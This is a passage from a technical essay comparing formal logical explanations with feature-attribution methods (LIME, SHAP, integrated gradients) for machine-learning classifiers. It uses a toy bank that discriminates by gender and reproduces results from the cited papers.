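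Boumazouza and colleagues explained larger image classifiers by using similar limits to free many pixels at once. They also weakened the guarantee. Each free pixel may change only slightly, so the explanation covers images very close to the original and leaves open what the network would do with the rest. Even so, the explanations were long:

| Network | Earlier method (VERIX+): pixels | Time | With FAME: pixels | Time |
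|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

The number of solver calls is a large part of the problem. VeriX, the predecessor of VERIX+, makes one call for every pixel, and in tests reported in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), adding layers increased its run time only moderately. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) puts the time at around an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even those trained to be easy to verify. A lender that uses boosted trees could therefore attach a proven explanation to every refusal, but a hospital could not do the same for every scan it reads with a large network.

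### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient set has to guarantee the model's decision for every matching input the features allow, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If the model would lend to this person, the solver may return them as a counterexample, and the explanation then needs an extra condition to exclude someone who cannot exist.

An obvious remedy is to give the solver domain constraints, facts about what inputs can occur. One might limit work experience to the number of years since the applicant turned 14. Constraints can only help to shorten explanations, since a set that is sufficient for all inputs is also sufficient for fewer of them. Somebody has to supply them, though Ignatiev and colleagues mention work that extracts them from data. Extracting them is riskier, because a kind of applicant who is missing from last year's data may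 still apply next year.

Another remedy uses only a sample of inputs and the model's decisions on them. The sample might be the training data or artificial inputs like those Anchors generates. A set of features is then sufficient if every input in the sample that shares their values got the same decision. Létoffé and colleagues call the results model-agnostic explanations because they require no description of the model. A program can also check them quickly by going through the sample.

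The guarantee holds only for the sample. Suppose that no woman with good credit applied to the bank last year. In the bank's records, everyone with good credit got a loan, so "good credit" is a sufficient explanation for a man's approval. An explanation that held for every possible applicant to the model would also have to include "man". A woman who read the shorter explanation and applied because she had good credit would be refused. The same error would occur if a solver were given the constraint that women never have good credit, extracted from the same records, because it would then prove that "good credit" is sufficient.

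*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites several papers on probabilistic abductive explanations, which relax the guarantee instead. They require the decision to stay the same with a certain probability, so the explanation no longer needs an extra condition because of a few odd inputs. This makes them similar to anchors, but it can invalidate the argument that one pass of the loop is enough.

Bob's refusal shows how. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the threshold is a probability of at least 0.7. If the program frees credit first, only "man" remains fixed. The bank refuses half of all men, so credit has to stay. Freeing gender then leaves "bad credit", which the program returns because it always leads to a refusal. But the bank refuses three-quarters of all applicants, so the empty explanation also meets the threshold and "bad credit" is not minimal. Adding "man"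 to the empty explanation lowers the probability of refusal from 0.75 to 0.5, which is below the threshold, whereas under the strict definition adding a condition can never make a sufficient set insufficient. Here the loop's mistake helps Bob, since "bad credit" tells him more than an empty explanation would.

### Long explanations and long lists

People may struggle to use an explanation with many conditions, even if every one is necessary. The boosted trees that Chagas and colleagues trained on spam data used 57 features, and their abductive explanations averaged 12 or 13, depending on the class. A refusal letter with 13 reasons would be accurate but hard to act on. Contrastive explanations are usually much shorter. In tests on boosted trees by Ignatiev and colleagues, they averaged two features and often had only one. A contrastive explanation may therefore be more useful to a person who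 wants a different decision.

A single decision can also have a very large number of explanations. If it has 30 contrastive explanations, each a pair of features, and no two pairs overlap, an abductive explanation must take one feature from each pair. That gives 2³⁰, or more than a billion, abductive explanations.

When the number is manageable, a program can use the duality to find them all. It picks a smallest possible set that contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation found so far, then checks whether that set is sufficient. If it is, the set is an abductive explanation. If not, the program uses the counterexample to find a new contrastive explanation. For Alice, the program begins with the empty set, which is not sufficient because a man with good credit gets a loan. It uses this counterexample to find that gender and credit together are a contrastive explanation.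 It then tries gender and credit separately, finds that each is sufficient, and stops because no other minimal set is left to try.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested this approach on automata that checked network traffic, DNA sequences and paths through mazes. A decision had an average of 50 abductive explanations and 255 contrastive ones. Runs that finished took about 20 seconds on average, but around 1,000 attempts on the maze problems timed out after ten minutes.

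No user wants to read 50 explanations, so they turn the list into a score for each feature, called formal feature attribution. The score is the share of abductive explanations in which the feature appears:

score(i) = (number of abductive explanations that contain i) / (number of abductive explanations)

The score no longer depends on the order of a loop, provided that the program has found every explanation. Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe it as an unbiased measure of a feature's influence, but it counts every explanation equally, whatever its length. In one of their mazes, a path of 13 moves fails to reach the exit, and this failure has eight abductive explanations. The eleventh move appears in five of them and has the highest score, 0.625. The thirteenth is the only move that guarantees failure by itself, since every 13-move path with the same last move fails. But it appears in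 only one explanation, which contains no other move, so it scores 0.125, tied for the lowest score above zero.

Alice's refusal has two abductive explanations, and each feature appears in one of them, so gender and credit both score 0.5.

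## What do feature attributions measure?

A feature attribution scores each feature's share in one output. Formal feature attribution computes these scores by counting proven explanations, which is too slow for large models. Most software instead changes the input and records how the output changes. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are the best-known methods of this kind, and they can explain a probability as easily as a yes-or-no decision. But their scores depend on which changed inputs someone chooses to test.

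### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", assumes that even a complicated model behaves almost like a straight line close to any one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure two years before they published Anchors:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
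2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. Record the black box's output for every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

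Here D is the distance between the case x and a copy z, and the width σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

The Old Boys' Club Bank shows how much the width matters. Suppose that switching off one of Alice's facts means drawing it at random with even odds. If both facts are off, the bank approves a quarter of the copies. If either is on, it approves none. With equal weights for all copies, the fitted model gives gender and credit −1/8 each. If every missing fact halves a copy's weight, both scores are −1/12. With a very narrow width, both approach zero because the bank refuses all of Alice's closest neighbours. (These figures omit the standard software's small penalty on large coefficients, described in *BayLIME* (2020).) *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) finds the same pattern in general. A very wide setting averages a feature's effect over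 all combinations of the others, while a very narrow one measures the effect of removing that feature alone. LIME has default widths, but users can set any value.

LIME cannot explain some behaviour at any width. Ribeiro and colleagues describe, for example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line will describe it well, though the software can report how poor the fit is.

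### Sharing out the gap from the average

SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the staff arrive one by one, an employee's share is the amount the profit rises when that employee walks in, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

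Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when those features keep their values from the case and the others vary. With no features fixed, v is the average output overall. With all of them fixed, it is the output for the case itself. If there are n features, the SHAP score of feature i is

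φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores of all the features add up to the gap between this output and the average output.

To compute Alice's scores, suppose that gender and credit are independent, that the two values of each are equally likely, and that an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The average output is then 1/4. Learning that an applicant is a woman, or has bad credit, lowers the expected output to 0, and learning the other fact cannot lower it further.

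| Order in which the facts become known | Change due to "woman" | Change due to "bad credit" |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, then credit | −1/4 | 0 |
| Credit, then gender | 0 | −1/4 |
| Average (SHAP score) | −1/8 | −1/8 |

The −1/8 for gender means that learning Alice is a woman lowers her expected chance of a loan by 12.5 percentage points, averaged over the two orders in which the facts can be learned. It does not measure the effect of changing her gender alone, which would be zero. It also does not show that the bank used both facts, since the rival bank would give her the same two scores.

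Lundberg and Lee's main argument for this formula is that no other satisfies three conditions together. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the claim more carefully and fills in definitions that the original left open. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's coefficients are the Shapley values if its regression uses one particular set of weights, which favour copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched on. Their program Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values this way.

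### Adding up gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models with smooth outputs. A gradient measures how steeply the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why measuring the gradient only at the case being explained is not enough. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the feature equals 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire output.

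Their solution is to pick a baseline input x′, such as a black image, move from it to the case in a straight line, and add up the gradients on the way:

IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the case and its output for the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. By comparison, following a single Shapley order through an image of 10,000 pixels takes 10,000 calls to the network.

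Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same change in a model's output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns half to each number, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

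Integrated gradients also depends on inputs between the baseline and the case, which may not exist. If gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and credit is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the formula "gender × credit" reproduces all the bank's decisions. With an approved man as the baseline, integrated gradients gives Alice −1/2 for each feature. But "gender² × credit" reproduces the same decisions and gives her −2/3 for gender and −1/3 for credit. The difference comes entirely from imaginary applicants who are partly male and have partly good credit. SHAP avoids this problem because it can be computed using only values that the features actually take.

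### Compared with whom?

All these scores compare the case with something else. For SHAP, that is usually a reference population from which the software draws replacement values. Changing the population changes the scores, even if the model stays the same:

| Reference population | Alice: gender | Alice: credit | Woman with good credit: gender | Woman with good credit: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
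| All four kinds of applicant, equally common | −1/8 | −1/8 | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| Approved applicants only | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Women only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the woman with good credit, a comparison with approved applicants gives the clearest answer, since gender accounts for the whole difference. Comparing her with other women hides the discrimination, because they were all refused too. Alice's two scores tie in every row because each is always minus half of the reference population's approval rate, so no choice of population will show which fact the bank used.

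Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a toy model with the same structure as the bank example. A moving company hires only men who are good at lifting. Among the applicants, 90 per cent are men and 50 per cent are good lifters. For a man who gets the job, Kernel SHAP assigns 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to being male, though the rule requires both equally. Being male gets a low score because nearly everybody in the reference population is male. A shortage of female applicants can therefore hide discrimination, as it can with anchors.

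Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference to fit the question. To explain why an essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays. In one of their tests, a model rated a high-income borrower's risk of default at 0.28, which was above the lender's threshold, so the loan was refused. Changing the reference from all applicants to accepted applicants raised the score for debt relative to income from 0.00 to 0.03, and the scores for income and credit rating from 0.00 to 0.02. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score with both references.

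Lenders in the United States face this choice when they write refusal letters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the official commentary on the credit rules accepts comparisons with all applicants or with those at or just above the passing score. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) show in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that even the choice among passing applicants can matter. They simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The late payments were the largest factor when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but the heavy borrowing was the largest when the comparison was with those who had a more similar payment history and used 27 per cent of their credit on average.

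A single baseline is simpler than a population but often more arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for every feature. The same model gives a man's gender a score of zero if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) notes that lenders commonly compare a refused applicant with a nearly perfect one, but considers a typical accepted applicant a more reasonable baseline. Pictures have a similar problem, since black pixels get no credit when the baseline is black. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends always reporting the baseline with the scores, which a bank that sent SHAP scores to its customers could easily do.

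### Filling in the missing features

Once the software has a reference population, it needs a rule for combining the population's values with those of the case. It can draw the missing features independently of the known ones, which may create people who could not exist, or it can draw them conditionally, using only values that occur together with the known ones.

Merrick and Taly's moving company example shows the difference. Suppose the company now selects only by gender, hiring every man, and that all the good lifters among the applicants are men. For a man who lifts well, independent filling gives gender 0.10 and lifting 0. Conditional filling gives them 0.05 each, so lifting gets half the credit even though the company ignores it. This happens because anyone who knows that an applicant lifts well can infer that he is a man.

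Spreading credit in this way can also be useful. If a bank stopped asking about gender but refused people with a work history typical of women, independent filling would give gender a score of zero, while conditional filling would give it a nonzero score. That might alert an auditor that work history was acting as a substitute for gender. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend independent filling to find which features a model uses, and conditional filling to find which features carry information about its output. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also regards them as answers to different questions.

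Conditional filling is harder in practice. If a record gives a height of 5.879 feet, few other people in the data will match it, so the software has to use similar records or train another model to estimate the missing values. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP conditionally and treated independence as a simplification. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the most common software now uses the independent version. Two programs that both compute "SHAP" values can therefore measure different things. They agree for Alice because either of her facts ensures a refusal, however the software fills in the other.

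### Sampling error

With 30 features, the Shapley formula for each score runs over more than 500 million sets S, so general-purpose software works with a random sample. It also compares the case with only some of the reference population. Merrick and Taly point out that an average score is the mean of many comparisons with single reference applicants, so the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval applies:

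mean score ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √N

where N is the number of comparisons. Alice's score for gender is −1/2 in comparisons with approved men, who make up a quarter of the population, and 0 in the rest. With 100 randomly chosen applicants, the estimate would usually fall between −0.17 and −0.08.

In a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly's estimates were much less certain with 100 comparisons than with the full test set. With 100 comparisons, the hour of the day had a score of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate had the wrong sign. The small average was also misleading, because the hour had the largest score of any feature in more than 60 per cent of the single comparisons, but its positive and negative scores cancelled out.

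Sampling error can change the reasons that an applicant receives. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same refusal with the same model, using German credit data. The top three features were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, and savings, the status of the current account and credit history in the other. Both runs used 100 background records, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. Across four data sets, they also found that rankings often changed even when the scores moved little, and even when the model was confident. Using more records helps but takes more time. Summarising the data into a few typical records made the results more stable, but sometimes moved them far from those based on the full data.

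Researchers who want to know which features matter overall often average the squared or absolute scores over many cases. This adds a bias, because squaring turns chance errors in either direction into positive numbers. For a measure based on squared errors, Gnasso corrects this by splitting the random draws into two batches, calculating the error with each, and multiplying the two errors together. The chance errors in the two batches are independent, so they cancel out on average. In simulations with 500 cases, his 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 91 and 96 per cent of the time. Whitehouse and colleagues constructed intervals for average absolute and squared SHAP scores, but these concern how features relate to the real outcome, such as default, rather than how a particular model uses them.

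Attributions can also be used to test whether a model treats groups differently. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) trains a second model to guess people's group, such as their gender, from the SHAP scores of the decisions about them. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, with the four kinds of applicant equally common, gender has a positive score for every man and a negative one for every woman, so the second model would always guess correctly. The scores of all the applicants together thus reveal a policy that Alice's own scores do not. However, the test would also flag a bank that judged everybody by credit alone, if men had better credit on average.

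### Attributions as applied statistics

Intervals show how precisely software has estimated a score, but a precise score can still be useless. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation produced after the fact is a statistic of a function. SHAP reduces a model, a population and a case to a short list of numbers, much as an average reduces a set of data to one number. The list explains something only if it answers a clear question that somebody has.

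Bordt and colleagues think counterfactual explanations pass this test because they show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Anchors also pass, since they describe a region in which similar cases get the same prediction. Attributions mostly fail because they are supposed to show which features were important, but different methods often give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues compare this with the p-value, which scientists regularly misread even though it has a precise meaning. A number without a precise meaning is even easier to misread. People have taken a score of zero to mean that a feature was irrelevant or, when the feature was a protected one, that the model was fair.

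They advise using a measure of fairness to find out whether a model is fair. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, this means comparing approval rates among applicants with good credit, which are 100 per cent for men and zero for women. These rates show the unfairness far more directly than the attribution of −1/8 does.

Their argument from disagreement does not rule out every attribution, though. The mean and the median often differ, yet both are useful. Merrick and Taly's approach uses SHAP for a fairly clear purpose, which is to account for the gap between this applicant's score and those of accepted applicants. It is harder to divide an effect that two features have jointly. Alice's output is 1 below that of an approved man, and SHAP assigns half of this difference to each feature because the rule treats them symmetrically. That is a reasonable way to divide it, but nothing the bank did makes an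 even split the correct one.

### The case for attributions

Defenders can reply that Shapley's conditions supply the missing justification. Bordt and colleagues accept that a formula can gain meaning from a proof that it alone has the properties any good answer should have. This is a good argument for dividing the total in Shapley's way once v is fixed. But the conditions do not determine the reference population or how to fill in missing features, and Merrick and Taly found that four methods based on the Shapley value gave four different pairs of scores for the same hired man. Chen and colleagues answer that any method requires a choice about how to treat correlated features, and that ordinary regression has the same difficulty.

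Attributions also have practical advantages. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs, so an engineer can use them to compare a neural network with a random forest. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network. For tree-based models, a specialised version of SHAP computes exact scores for a given set of reference records, which removes the error from estimating the Shapley formula by sampling. No solver can yet produce proven explanations for as many kinds of model.

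The strongest evidence that feature attributions are useful comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of new messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The model had learned a pattern that would not hold outside this collection, and its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

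Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a fault in a network that predicts whether molecules will act on a biological target. The method gave identical scores to several atoms in the same molecule, even though those atoms were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their neighbours. They also applied the method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the scores were concentrated around the edges of what looked like lesions. A specialist could compare those areas with the photograph before deciding whether to accept the grade.

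In such work, an engineer only needs a score to decide where to look. The engineer can then count how often a word occurs or read the network's design, and a misleading score wastes an afternoon. Alice cannot follow up on her two scores of −1/8 because she has no access to the bank's model or its records.

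## When logic and attributions disagree, which is right?

A logical explanation and a SHAP score can contradict each other about the same decision. Létoffé and colleagues built a model with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, in which the feature that determines the output has a SHAP score of zero and the other feature receives all the attribution.

### A zero for the feature that decides

When x₁ is 1, the model returns 1. The value of x₂ makes a difference only when x₁ is 0.

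| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the case to explain. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, but fixing x₂ at 1 does not, because the output could be 3/2. Therefore x₁ is the only abductive explanation, and x₂ is irrelevant.

SHAP needs the average output for each set of fixed features. Létoffé and colleagues treat the four inputs as equally likely:

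| Fixed features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, a change of +1/4. Learning it after x₂ lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, a change of −1/4. These changes cancel, so x₁ scores 0. Learning x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so x₂ scores 1/4. Anyone who relied on these scores to get a different output would change x₂, but the output would stay the same.

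*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk by Marques-Silva (2026), generalises the example by replacing −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α is any number except zero. The score of x₁ is still 0 and that of x₂ is α, so an irrelevant feature can have a score of any size. The score of x₁ is exactly 0 only if x₂ is 0 and 1 equally often. If x₂ is 1 in only 40 per cent of inputs, x₁ scores 0.05 in the original model, but x₂ scores 0.3, so the irrelevant feature still scores higher.

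### From truth tables to smooth models

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva first made this argument in a series of reports in 2023, beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They worked at first with Boolean functions, whose features and outputs each have two possible values. In his talk, Marques-Silva gives counts for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features, which make 1,048,576 decisions in total, and reports the share of functions with each fault. The last column shows his counts divided by the number of decisions, a share that matters more to someone who receives a single explanation.

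| Fault | Functions affected | Decisions affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than zero | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

These comparisons ignore whether a score is positive or negative. The worst fault is rare, but the most common one also occurs at the Old Boys' Club Bank. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, Bob's gender has a SHAP score of +1/8, even though it is irrelevant to his refusal.

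*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) addressed the objection that nobody uses such tiny functions by examining two decision trees published by others. An irrelevant feature received a score of larger magnitude than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients in a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and in 82 of 486 cases in a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. One of the 151 patients was over five, lived in a rural area and was not vomiting. Age plus either of the other two facts guaranteed the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant, yet it scored −0.14, while vomiting and area scored 0.04 each.

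The next objection was that many models have smooth numerical outputs. Létoffé and colleagues answer it in stages, starting with a model whose two features can take any value between −1/2 and 3/2. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2. Otherwise, it is x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below 1/2 and x₂ + 1 if it is not. At the point (1, 1), the average output is 1/2 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only x₁ fixed, 3/2 with only x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/2.

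That model's output jumps when x₁ crosses 1/2, so the paper adds a Lipschitz continuous model, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The new model's formula gives the same averages as the first example, 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, and therefore the same scores, so Lipschitz continuity alone does not prevent the problem. (The paper prints the averages of the jumping model here, apparently by mistake.)

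### Replacing the average with a test of sufficiency

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that the trouble lay in counting every set of features as a possible coalition. Létoffé and colleagues now blame the quantity that SHAP divides up. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a test:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise

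A feature's corrected score is then the share of all orders in which adding that feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, trace this approach to a measure of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. By that measure, a voter is powerful if they often turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

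In the two-feature example, adding x₁ makes the set sufficient in both orders, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The score also works for categories such as "flu" and "cold", which have no meaningful average.

Marques-Silva describes an earlier compromise that replaced the average output with the probability that the decision stays the same. That probability is an anchor's precision. The compromise removed the faults in models with more than two possible outputs but not in Boolean models, so the final version requires a guarantee.

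At the bank, with all four kinds of applicant equally common, the two methods give these scores:

| Applicant | SHAP: gender | SHAP: credit | Corrected: gender | Corrected: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit | +3/8 | +3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Man, bad credit (Bob) | +1/8 | −3/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Woman, good credit | −3/8 | +1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman, bad credit (Alice) | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

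The corrected scores are clearer for Bob and for the woman with good credit, but not for Alice, whose two features still tie. The scores also have no negative values, so they cannot show whether a feature helped or harmed an applicant.

Exact attribution scores can be very slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple kinds of classifier, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Any score that is zero only for irrelevant features is hard to compute for the same reason. The paper's program, nuSHAP, avoids this problem by testing sufficiency on a sample of inputs. It took 49 seconds per image on handwritten digits, compared with 281 for SHAP. But a feature that scores zero in nuSHAP may still matter for an input outside the sample.

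### How different are the rankings?

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 data sets, using 50 cases from each, or 20 for the digits. For each case they ranked the features by both methods and measured how much the two top-five lists overlapped. The table shows the results when SHAP's features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores. This is the fairer comparison, since corrected scores are never negative.

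| Data set | Model | Mean overlap | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| adult | logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
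| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| MNIST digits | neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

They summarize the results as "essentially no correlation" between the two methods. This is true of the digits and nearly true of coil2000, but not of iris or mux6.

The measure, called rank-biased overlap, needs some care to read. With the settings in the paper, half the weight depends on whether the two top features match, a quarter on the top two, an eighth on the top three, and so on. Because the calculation stops at five features, identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four. Rankings that share their top feature and nothing else in the top five score 0.69. A completely reversed top five scores 0.12. (Marques-Silva's talk puts this last figure at 0.42, which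 is what equal weights would give.)

The two methods therefore chose the same top feature in at least about 80 per cent of the iris cases, but in at most about one in eight coil2000 cases. Some of the overlap on the small data sets is luck, since two random rankings would average 0.41 with four features and 0.30 with six, as in mux6 and corral. Even so, the results for iris and mux6 are well above chance. A fairer summary is that the methods often agree on small problems and usually disagree on large ones.

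The experiment cannot show which ranking is better. Marques-Silva concludes that SHAP's results are of very poor quality, but this assumes that the corrected ranking is the right standard. The corrected ranking has its own problems on the digits, where nuSHAP used about 2,900 sampled inputs with 784 pixels each. Few of these inputs may share any particular combination of pixel values, so a small set of pixels can pass the test just because the sample contains no counterexample.

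### The case for SHAP's answer

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the reply that SHAP and logical relevance may simply measure different things. It is a better reply than they allow. SHAP divides up the gap between this output and the average output, and in the two-feature example it does so correctly. Averaging over single comparisons, as Merrick and Taly recommend, shows where the scores come from:

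| Compared with | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), output −1/2 | +1/2 | +1 |
| (0, 1), output 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0), output 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), output 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The attribution for x₁ is zero because two opposite effects cancel, and both are visible in the separate comparisons. The credit for x₂ comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), where changing x₂ alone would raise the output.

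Huang and Marques-Silva object that SHAP's defenders promised more than this. They quote an influential 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. Mathematically, "no influence" means that the feature makes no difference in any combination with the others. x₂ does have influence in this sense, because it changes the output whenever x₁ is 0. But in ordinary English, most people would say that x₂ had no influence on this output. The formula therefore satisfies the claim as mathematically defined, but the wording is easy to misread.

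For numerical outputs, the logical result also depends on how far an output may move and still count as the same, which Létoffé and colleagues have to specify. Suppose a user of the two-feature model regards any difference of up to 1/2 as unimportant. Fixing x₂ at 1 then also guarantees the output, since 1 and 3/2 count as the same. Both features become relevant, and each has a corrected score of 1/2.

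SHAP's answer can also be the more useful one. Bob's gender did not cause his refusal, and the corrected score of zero reflects that. But his SHAP score of +1/8 reflects the bank's favouring of men, which an auditor would want to know about. Létoffé and colleagues define SHAP scores as misleading when they fail to match relevance, which determines the better answer only for people who want to know about relevance.

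An applicant who has been refused usually wants to know what would change the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a minimal set of changes that alters a decision never includes an irrelevant feature, so for this purpose the logical answer is right and a SHAP ranking can mislead the applicant. SHAP is better suited to explaining why an output is higher or lower than those of a comparison group.

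### One set of scores, two opposite models

Attribution methods also disagree with each other, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) say that different methods often give widely different results, citing Krishna and colleagues (2024) among other evidence. They also cite Kumar and colleagues (2020), who gave examples of Shapley values misrepresenting features' contributions when the features depend on each other in intricate ways. Picking one method would end the disagreement but would not guarantee that its scores reveal how the model behaves.

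Bilodeau and colleagues proved impossibility theorems about this in 2024. As Günther and colleagues summarise them, feature attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties in general settings. For example, a second model could ignore x₁ and return 1 if x₂ is 1 and 1/2 if x₂ is 0. Its average output is 3/4, its output at (1, 1) is 1, and its SHAP scores there are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. All four numbers are the same for the model of Létoffé and colleagues, even though x₁ alone settles the output in that model and x₂ alone settles it in this one. Someone who saw only the scores would have to guess which feature could change the output.

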